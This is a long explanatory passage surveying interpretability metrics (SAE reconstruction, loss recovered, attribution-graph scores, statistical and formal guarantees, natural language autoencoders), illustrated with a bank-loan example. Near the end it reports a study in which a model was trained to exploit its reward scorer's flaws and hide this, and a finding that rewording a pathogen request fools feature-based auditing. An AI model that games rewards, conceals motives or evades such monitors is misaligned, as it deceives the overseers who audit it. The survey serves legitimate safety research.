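*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a real case almost as lopsided. Gurnee and colleagues split a language model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part, built from 16 directions that affect which words the model is likely to produce, typically held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped this part for the same part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping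 the remainder, which held most of the variance, did this in only 5 percent. The gap is large, although the choice of 16 directions was somewhat arbitrary and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

### Loss recovered

A measure called loss recovered gets closer to behaviour. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. They measure this with the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

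loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, the SAE recovers (10 − 2.2) ÷ (10 − 2.0), or 97.5 percent, of the loss.

As with a circuit's faithfulness score, the result depends on the kind of ablation. Shi and colleagues note that some researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zeros. If using the average gave a loss of 4, the same SAE would recover only 90 percent. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the increase in loss as well as the percentage. In this example, the increase is 0.2 with either kind of ablation.

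A small increase in loss can mean a serious drop in ability. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* estimated in 2024 that GPT-4, with its activations passed through an SAE, performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The percentage of loss recovered can still be high in such a case, because each further improvement in a language model takes much more computing power than the last. If ten times the computing power would reduce a model's loss from 2.2 to 2.0, the SAE in the example above recovers 97.5 percent of the loss but leaves the model performing like one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

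Newer work mostly reports other measures on other models, so it is hard to say how much of the GPT-4 gap researchers have closed since. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered from 0.94 to 0.98 for SAEs trained on different amounts of data. Two of them had almost the same loss recovered, 0.972 and 0.967, but scored 0.892 and 0.659 on a test of feature absorption, where 1 is best. The one with the worse absorption score was trained on a hundred times as much data. Two SAEs could therefore preserve the bank's decisions equally well, even if one's "missed payment" feature more often failed to activate on missed mortgage payments.

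### Influence in an attribution graph

A share of influence on the output would answer the regulator's question most directly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced two such measures for attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features influenced which others on one prompt.

The researchers first trained a replacement model. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and an MLP, which processes the information at each word. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLPs with a large set of sparsely active features, each of which can contribute to every later layer. When these features replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so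 that easy words would not inflate the result.

To study one prompt, the researchers add the replacement model's mistakes back in as fixed corrections, called error nodes, so that its output exactly matches the original's. The graph contains the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the output. For each node, they ignore the signs of the incoming influences and scale them to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the scaled influences along it. They can then calculate two scores.

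- The replacement score is the total strength of all paths that run from the prompt's words to the output without passing through an error node.
- The completeness score is Σwf ÷ Σw, summed over the features and the output. For each node, f is the share of its incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, and w is its own influence on the output (1 for the output itself).

Suppose information passes through four steps between the applicant's form and her refusal, and at each step 90 percent of the influence comes from features or the form and 10 percent from an error node. The completeness score measures the explained share of influence at each step, so it is 0.90. The replacement score counts only influence that is explained at every step from the form to the refusal, so it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66.

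Anthropic's example graphs show how the research model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With 10 million cross-layer features, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With the same number of features in separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was 0.78 but the replacement score was 0.37. Shi and colleagues suggest that shorter paths account for much of the difference in replacement score. The average path had 2.3 steps in one of Anthropic's cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in the single-layer version, and a shorter path is less likely to include an error node.

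Later cross-layer transcoders have reached higher scores on some models.

| Work | Model explained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues (example graph) | 18-layer research model | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *CLT-Forge* (2026) | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The models and prompts differ, so the table doesn't measure progress precisely. The scores for *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training these tools, come from smaller models than Qwen3-8B. Zhuo and colleagues averaged theirs over 100 prompts whose next tokens were hard to predict. On that test, almost two-fifths of the influence still passed through computation that nobody can interpret.

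A high score doesn't make a graph readable either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1, because nothing is missing. Such a graph would be nearly useless to a regulator, since most neurons have no clear meaning. Using more features tends to raise the score because less is missing.

Ignoring the direction of each influence creates another problem. Suppose an applicant's refusal score is 2, made up of +5 for her debts, −4 for her steady job and +1 from an error node. Ignoring signs, the features account for 9 of the 10 points of influence, so the graph's coverage is 90 percent. But the features add a net 1 point to her score, the same as the error node. If approval requires a score of 1 or less, she is refused because of the error node, which the graph leaves unexplained.

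### What the scores leave out

People rarely read a whole attribution graph because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. They report the results for a graph of how a model completed an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
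| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 nodes are too many for a refusal letter. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simple diagram of the most interesting ones, like the diagram for Claude's preeclampsia answer. They deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often omit necessary but obvious features, such as one that represents "this is a maths problem". People read the diagram rather than the full graph, so quoting the graph's score would overstate the coverage of the explanation they see.

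The scores also don't measure how the model decides which words to attend to. In one example, a model had to pick the year World War II ended from a list, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on words that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on which words the model attended to. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, so this omission creates no error node and doesn't lower the score. If a language model chose "refuse" from a list of options, a graph could score 1 while showing only that the model had copied the word from the list.

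The graph also omits inactive features. If an applicant is refused because a feature for "has a guarantor" stayed off, the graph will not show that feature unless researchers already suspect it matters and add it.

Error nodes can also make a behavior impossible to trace. Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They found this unsurprising because the prompt looked nothing like ordinary text. But people often ask for an explanation because a case is unusual, and an average score from ordinary prompts is weak evidence about such cases.

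The graph may also fail to predict what the model would do if something changed. To test this, the researchers made the same change to the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a squared error of about 40 percent. The differences compounded in later layers. The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, and their size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger sets of features.

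A graph with a high score for the applicant's actual application could poorly predict what would happen if she paid off a loan, because the error nodes hold fixed values for that application and would have different values if her debts were lower. The graphs do carry useful information about the original model, since their estimates of how strongly features affect one another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects of real ablations on 20 prompts. For advice to applicants, though, rerunning the application with the lower debt is safer than relying on the graph.

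Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a percentage of prompts, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. Even in the successful cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that a clean result from a safety audit with these tools should make people only slightly more confident that the model is safe.

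### Dark matter

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of a model that their features fail to capture. Shi and colleagues found that researchers use it to mean unexplained variance, influence that passes through error nodes, or prompts without a satisfying explanation. A model could therefore have 27 percent dark matter by one definition and 75 percent by another.

Larger sets of features reduce the unexplained variance, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cut it by about 11 percent. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

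The trend may also level off. Engels and colleagues, whose results the survey reports, studied a layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B and fitted the formula

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features. An SAE with 16,384 features would leave about 31 percent of the variance unexplained, and one with a million features about 22 percent. By this formula, even an infinitely large SAE would leave 18.6 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that this limit is an extrapolation from one type of tool, and a different method might do better.

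Some of the remainder may contain nothing to explain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), whose *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* produced the GPT-4 estimate, also fitted a curve with a constant and suggested that activations contain some unstructured noise. As support, the survey reports that adding features helped very little when Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random data. If they are right, an FVE of 1 is the wrong target, and nobody yet knows the right one.

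But some of the remainder follows a pattern. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of an SAE's error from the original activation with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. The errors therefore seem to concentrate on certain inputs, much as the rule's 60 mistakes all concerned self-employed applicants. One likely reason is that SAEs are worse at finding rare features, as experiments with artificial data have shown. At the bank, an immigrant without a local credit record might get a much less complete explanation than the average applicant.

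### Why the percentages don't multiply

An explanation passes through several steps on its way to the regulator, and the scores for those steps should not be multiplied into an overall score. Suppose the bank's SAE explains 90 percent of the variance, its features carry 80 percent of the influence, 75 percent of their names pass a test, and the final rule agrees with 94 percent of decisions. The product is 51 percent, but this is not the share of the network's behaviour that the bank has explained.

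The product of the two percentages isn't a share of anything, mainly because they have different denominators. Ninety percent of the variance might account for nearly all of the influence or hardly any. A method with a higher FVE can also have a lower replacement score. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the method with the worst FVE, 0.68, had the second-best replacement score, 0.589, partly because it used more active features for each token. Another method had an FVE of 0.72 but a replacement score of 0.577.

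Multiplying percentages can give the wrong result even when the denominators match. Suppose two steps are each correct for 90 percent of the same set of applications. Multiplying gives 81 percent, which assumes the mistakes are unrelated. Both steps are correct for 90 percent if they fail on the same applications, but for only 80 percent if they never fail on the same one. The work on dark matter gives some reason to expect mistakes to cluster.

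A guarantee for one step may also not extend to the next. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves results about how well newly trained readouts can recover information from a reconstruction. The paper states that these results don't show that the model's own later layers could use the reconstruction, or that labelled concepts would be concentrated in a few features.

Multiplying the percentages is valid if each is a share of the one before. For example, if features carry 60 percent of the influence on a refusal, and half of that influence comes from features with correct names, correctly named features carry 30 percent of the influence. The bank can also avoid the problem by testing the finished explanation directly. It could report separately how often the explanation predicts the network's decisions on new applications and how often it predicts the effect of an intervention.

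### From feature names to expert concepts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into components, describing what they do, and testing the descriptions. Most of the coverage figures above measure only the first step, so even a perfect score on one of them would not show that the components have been described correctly.

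| Figure | A percentage of what? | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a rule | Decisions | Whether the network uses the rule's concepts |
| FVE | Variation in activations | Whether the variation affects decisions |
| Loss recovered | The loss caused by removing a layer's activations | What the features mean |
| Completeness score | Influence entering the important nodes of a graph | How attention chose what to pass on |
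| Replacement score | Influence from the prompt to the output | Whether anyone can read the graph |

None of the technical scores measures translation. An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if every label is wrong, and shuffling the names of the bank's features would not change the loss recovered or either graph score. Agreement with a rule could change, because the rule uses credit officers' concepts. But agreement only compares decisions, so it can be high even if the engineers matched those concepts to the wrong features.

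*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions of the completeness and replacement scores that count only features that software has grouped under a concept, and treat the rest as unexplained. This is an improvement, because the scores would fall if many influential features fitted no group. But they would still count a feature that the software had put in the wrong group, and a group with a sensible name may not match the profession's definition of the concept.

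A figure for the last step would have to combine influence with expert judgement. The engineers would score each influential feature against credit officers' judgements on new applications, using a measure such as F1, and add up the influence of the features that met a standard set in advance. Suppose features account for 60 percent of the influence on a refusal, named features for 45 percent, and features that pass this test for 25 percent. The bank could claim to have translated 25 percent of the influence into credit officers' terms. If the officers later found that a feature responsible for 10 of those 25 points tracked the number of credit cards instead of debt, the figure would drop to 15 percent, but none of the technical scores would change.

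## Coverage estimates with statistical or formal guarantees

Unlike an average over tested cases, a guarantee also applies to cases that engineers haven't tested. A statistical guarantee limits how often an explanation fails in a stated population, with a stated probability that the limit is wrong. A formal guarantee is a proof that the explanation doesn't fail by more than a stated amount on any input in a stated set.

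### What a random sample can guarantee

The bank's engineers draw 3,000 of last year's decisions at random and find that their explanations account for all of them. The true rate of unexplained decisions, p, could still be above zero. The chance of drawing 3,000 decisions without an unexplained one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The engineers can therefore report, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 0.1 percent of decisions, or 1,000 in a million, are unexplained.

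Engineers who followed this procedure many times would report too low a bound at most one time in twenty. They have to finalize the explanations and the standard for calling a decision unexplained before they draw the sample. If they found a failure, repaired the explanation and tested it again on the same 3,000 decisions, the guarantee would no longer hold.

When there are some failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n), where n is the sample size and δ is the accepted chance of error. For the rule that agreed with the network on 940 of 1,000 applications, the margin is 3.9 percentage points at δ = 0.05. If the applications were a random sample and the engineers wrote the rule before seeing them, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rule agrees with the network on at least about 90 percent of the population sampled.

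The guarantee can fail when future cases come from a different population. Suppose immigrants without a local credit record were 1 percent of last year's applicants, and the explanations fail for 5 percent of them and for nobody else. The overall failure rate is 0.05 percent, which is below the bound of 0.1 percent. If this group grows to 20 percent of applicants next year, the rate rises to 1 percent, ten times the bound, although the network and the explanations have not changed. A separate bound for the group would have given some warning, because the sample contains only about 30 of these applicants, and 30 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent.

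### Guarantees for feature names

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats naming a neuron as machine learning in reverse. In ordinary training, researchers start with a human concept such as "cat" and search for a network that matches it. To name a neuron or an SAE feature, they instead search a list of concepts for the one that matches it best. Yan and colleagues could therefore adapt the theory of how well a trained network will do on new cases.

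Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured match is within r of the true match for every concept on the list at once. If the measure is accuracy, the share of cases on which feature and concept agree, then

r = √(ln(2m/δ) ÷ 2n)

where m is the number of concepts and n the number of labelled cases. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, r is 2.3 percentage points. The winning concept may look up to r better than it is, and the best concept up to r worse, so the chosen name is within 4.6 points of the best one on the list. A long list costs little, since r would still be 1.4 points with a single concept.

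Coverage of rare concepts is much harder to guarantee. For the AUC, the formula also divides by ρ(1 − ρ) inside the root, where ρ is the share of cases that show the concept. If that share is one in 1,000, r rises to 0.73 with the same list and sample, which makes the bound useless. The margin for accuracy stays narrow, but high accuracy is weak evidence of a match here, because a feature that never activated would agree with such a concept 99.9 percent of the time.

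The theorem also requires a finite list of concepts and a random sample of cases. A language model that writes names freely isn't choosing from a list, although engineers could keep the name it wrote unchanged and test it on new cases.

To measure stability, Yan and colleagues resampled their images 100 times and named each neuron again. With one naming method, each neuron's most common name came up in 91 percent of runs on average in one image model and only 28 percent in another. They therefore propose reporting a set of likely names, and prove a lower bound on the chance that the set contains the right one. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and matches the neuron better than the others by a fixed margin. It also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all resample the same images, so an unrepresentative collection could bias every run.

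An example from Yan and colleagues shows why the first assumption matters. An explanation attributes a chest X-ray model's diagnosis of pneumonia to a neuron labelled "lung opacity", but the neuron responds to one hospital's markings on the image. If "hospital markings" isn't on the list, all 100 runs could still return "lung opacity".

### A certificate for SAE reconstructions

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive a statistical guarantee for SAEs. They run a language model on 2.24 million tokens and build a feature pool from every SAE feature that ranks among the 64 strongest on at least one token. They then measure three quantities on new passages.

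- The proxy risk is the model's average loss when a reconstruction made only from the pool replaces one layer's activations.
- The reconstruction gap is the average difference between the model's normal loss and its loss with the SAE's unrestricted reconstruction.
- The support mismatch is the share of inputs that need a feature from outside the pool.

The certificate is an upper bound on the original model's average loss:

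loss ≤ proxy risk + reconstruction gap + Δ × support mismatch + sampling margin

Here Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, because the model's loss could be as high as possible on inputs that the pool doesn't cover. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, tested on 10,000 passages, the four terms are about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, for a total of 7.9. Guessing every token at random would give a loss of 17.0 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate informative if it is below this value, and they obtained such certificates for three models.

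| Model | Passages tested | Direct bound on the model's loss | Bound through the SAE | Loss from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5,008 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 17.0 |

The direct bound comes from running the original model on the same passages and adding a Hoeffding margin. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that it is tighter than the certificate, so bounding the model's loss doesn't require an SAE. They argue that an informative certificate shows that the SAE's reconstruction keeps enough of the model's predictive ability to support a bound, while the direct bound gives no information about the SAE.

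But random guessing is a weak baseline. At layer 30, the model with the SAE inserted matched the original model's most likely next token only 67 percent of the time. The reconstruction gap is more useful to an auditor than the total. By the same formulas, it is at most about 1.2 bits in the population.

At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B, the first three terms alone total more than 17 bits, so no amount of data would make the certificate informative. Part of this failure may be because the test kept only 64 features per token, while this SAE normally uses 192.

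Their second caveat is that the certificate does not show whether people can understand the features. The certificate is also an average, so an SAE could pass and still give a misleading reading of a particular sentence. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for the worst case instead. In their example, a small change to the wording of a request about cultivating a pathogen makes the dominant features describe workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

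For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 strongest SAE features before and after. The overlap averaged 0.37 across layers, where 1 means the features stayed the same. They then used verification software to bound how far the SAE's reconstruction could differ from a layer's activations anywhere in a region of activations around a sentence. Retraining the SAE to reduce that difference lowered the bound by about 90 percent at layer 6. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay in the top 20.

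Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token after 21 percent of the one-word substitutions. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from sampled activations because the software cannot yet trace every possible synonym through the whole model. They add that an SAE can be faithful by their definition and still have no feature for something unsafe.

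### Circuits with proofs

Verification software can also compare a circuit with the network it came from. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network to a copy of the circuit and use the software to bound the difference between the two outputs. They prove three kinds of property.

Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's for every input in a region. Patching robustness means that it stays within that tolerance when the components outside the circuit take any values that some input in the region could produce. Minimality limits how many unnecessary components the circuit can contain. Its weakest form requires at least one component to be indispensable, and its strongest requires that no smaller circuit meets the same requirements.

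Each circuit covers only three test images and the images that differ from one of them by at most a tiny amount per pixel, such as 0.01 for handwritten digits. The table compares circuits checked only on the three images with circuits proved input-robust.

| What the network does | Components in the network | Average size, ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold across the region | Average size, proved circuit |
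|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |
| Reads handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Recognises objects in photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |

Most ordinary circuits therefore failed on some input very close to the images they had worked on, and adding a few components was enough to prevent this. Finding a proved circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for an ordinary search. Guarantees over larger regions can also explain very little, because the circuit may have to include nearly the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel of a digit to change by 0.05, the average proved circuit grew to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons.

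A provably minimal circuit can be incomplete. An applicant may have two problems, either of which is enough for a refusal, as with an OR gate. A circuit that detects only one of these problems can pass both robustness tests for very similar applications, so the smallest proved circuit would omit the other problem.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend formal guarantees to larger models by proving narrower claims, such as which word an attention head attends to most. They tested two GPT-2 heads that earlier researchers had both labelled as detecting repeated names. Allowing for a very small change to the numbers that represent the words, they could certify one head's behaviour on all 60 test sentences and the other's on only one. Even without that change, the second head attended to the expected word in only 36 of the 60 sentences.

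The practical significance of such a region is unclear. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of the size they studied are 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest replacement word, so the region around a sentence would contain no other real sentence. Their results for deeper layers also depend on an error estimate based on samples.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) checks circuits in a GPT-2-sized model after replacing some of its attention heads with short programs. Somani notes that the proofs apply to the altered model. A bank relying on such proofs would have to use the altered model for its decisions.

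### Compact proofs of performance

A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to prove how well the model performs without running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small one-layer models to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on an average of 99.92 percent of the roughly 17 million possible inputs, which are few enough to test them all.

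The researchers found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. They turned this explanation into shorter proofs by assuming the worst case for everything it left out. In effect, a compact proof is an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the values that would reduce performance most.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed over all inputs | Approximate number of calculations |
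|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Split the model into its main parts and check each one | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since a better explanation should give a higher guarantee from a shorter proof. The gap between 70.2 and 99.92 percent reflects how much the explanation leaves uncertain, though a loose proof could also widen it. The result covers every possible input and, unlike a sampling bound, has no error probability.

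The method is hard to use on larger models mainly because small unexplained errors add up. Gross and colleagues point out that a proof must assume these errors combine in the worst way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Somebody also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a type of SAE that reconstructs several layers from a single set of features. For a small story-writing model, the resulting bounds were informative within a layer but not for the model as a whole.

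Compact proofs also need an exact definition of a correct answer. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for deciding which loans a bank should refuse. Even a proof that a bank's network follows the bank's credit policy in 95 percent of cases wouldn't establish why a particular loan was refused.

### Whether experts could certify the concept

None of these methods guarantees that an explanation uses the right expert concept. Like the technical coverage scores, the guarantees for SAEs, circuits and performance don't depend on what the features are called. Yan and colleagues' bound concerns names, but it guarantees only that the chosen name matches about as well as the best one on the list.

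A test on cases labelled by experts could supply part of what is missing. The bank would finalize its translation before drawing new decisions at random. Credit officers would judge whether each stated reason applied to the applicant, without seeing the network's activations. Separately, the engineers would remove the concept from the activations and check whether the score changed as the explanation predicted. A decision would count as explained only if it passed both checks. If 15 of 300 decisions failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be just under 8 percent, so the bank could claim that its explanations hold for at least 92 percent of decisions in that population.

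The officers' judgement limits what such a test can establish. If two officers disagree on 5 percent of applications, a measured failure rate of 5 percent might come from the officers, the translation or both. Testing rare concepts also requires many labelled applications. To show with 95 percent confidence that a feature misses no more than 1 percent of the applicants who have a certain problem, the bank needs to test about 300 such applicants and find no misses. If one applicant in 100 has the problem, officers would have to label about 30,000 randomly drawn applications. Testing many names at once adds less of a burden. With 40 names and no failures in 3,000 cases, the upper bound on each name's failure rate rises only from 0.1 to about 0.22 percent if all 40 bounds are to hold together.

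A wrong name is harder to detect when it almost always fits, such as "short credit history" for a feature that responds to youth. If the two concepts differ for only 1 percent of applicants, a random sample of 300 contains about three who could reveal the mistake. The bank could instead test 300 applicants for whom the concepts differ, and if the feature followed credit history every time, it could put the failure rate in that group below 1 percent. But someone must first suspect that the feature tracks age.

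If nobody does, the bound from a random sample still limits how many decisions the mistake could affect, but it can't show which ones.

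## Explanations of activations written in plain language

All the guarantees for names apply only when somebody has already matched a feature to a concept. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips this step and describes a whole activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

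### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model that researchers want to explain. It handles one activation at a time, taken from one layer at one token. Its training repeats four steps.

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one word, and writes a few short descriptions of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and produces an activation.
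3. A program measures the squared distance between the new activation and the original.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance and rewards the verbalizer for texts that made it small.

An unmodified copy used as the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both copies initial training, called a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's answers from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the answers. Claude saw only the passages, not the activations, so its answers were guesses.

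After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was typically 0.3 to 0.4. The four steps then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its original writing style.

An NLA's FVE measures only how well the reconstructor rebuilds activations, so, as with an SAE, it can be high even if the words are wrong. Suppose the bank replaced its network with a language model that reads applications as text, and an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 described one activation as "debts too high for her income, refusal likely". The regulator might mistake the FVE for a coverage figure and conclude that this sentence covers 70 percent of the model's reasons.

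### Rhymes, training data and a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one explanation by intervening on the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

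The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the steering might simply have made the model more likely to say it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, which increased odd answers more than steering with a random direction did. The edit did not mention any number, so this is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

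The most practical success of the explanations was helping researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, references to Russian appeared in the explanations long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers began to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

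Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent uncovered the motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA, but in less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The agent could not see the training data in either case. The NLA was built from copies of the model under investigation, so its explanations may have drawn on information about the flaws in its own weights.

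The bank could likewise use an NLA to suggest influences missing from its list of reasons. Each of these successes needed a further check, such as an intervention or a search of the training data, before anyone could rely on the explanation.

### True themes and invented details

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, which are specific claims that are false or have no basis in what they describe. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and compare each claim with the passage the model had been reading. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64 percent of claims about themes fitted the passage, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular names and 24 percent of claims about other details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation cited a well-known chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

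The researchers recommend reading the explanations for themes, and giving a specific claim more weight if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They also check findings by other methods before relying on them. This is sensible advice for an investigator who wants ideas, but a refusal letter needs more than a theme such as consumer credit. It has to say whether the reason is missed payments or a short credit history, and NLAs most often get that kind of detail wrong.

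Smaller models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source passage contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of their claims. For example, one passage gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about somebody's real name, but incorrectly gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

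A claim can be true of the model without having any support in the passage, so these percentages should be read with care. This method could have counted a mention of the rabbit as unsupported if the explanation made it before the model had written the word, but invented names are harder to explain this way.

Lek and colleagues gave the explanations to another model and asked it to pick the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates, without showing it the passage. It chose correctly 97 to 99 percent of the time. An explanation can therefore help predict text even when most of its claims are wrong.

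More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of these claims stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased along with the FVE. They then based the reward on how well a text narrowed down the whole range of possible activations, instead of on a single reconstruction. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and reduced unsupported claims, but 61 to 73 percent of claims were still unsupported.

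### How little truth a good score requires

Lek and colleagues cite an independent experiment on the warm start, in which researchers trained two NLAs for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one from Claude's normal guesses and the other from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. Claude later judged the claims of both NLAs on 1,000 new passages.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Claims that fitted the passage |
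|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The FVE was almost the same, although one NLA made accurate claims about ten times as often as the other. Training also lowered the normal NLA's accuracy from its level after the warm start, when 21 percent of its claims fitted the passage. One likely explanation is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which matters a lot for rebuilding the activation there. Training did remove useless material. When the researchers added a sentence to every description saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

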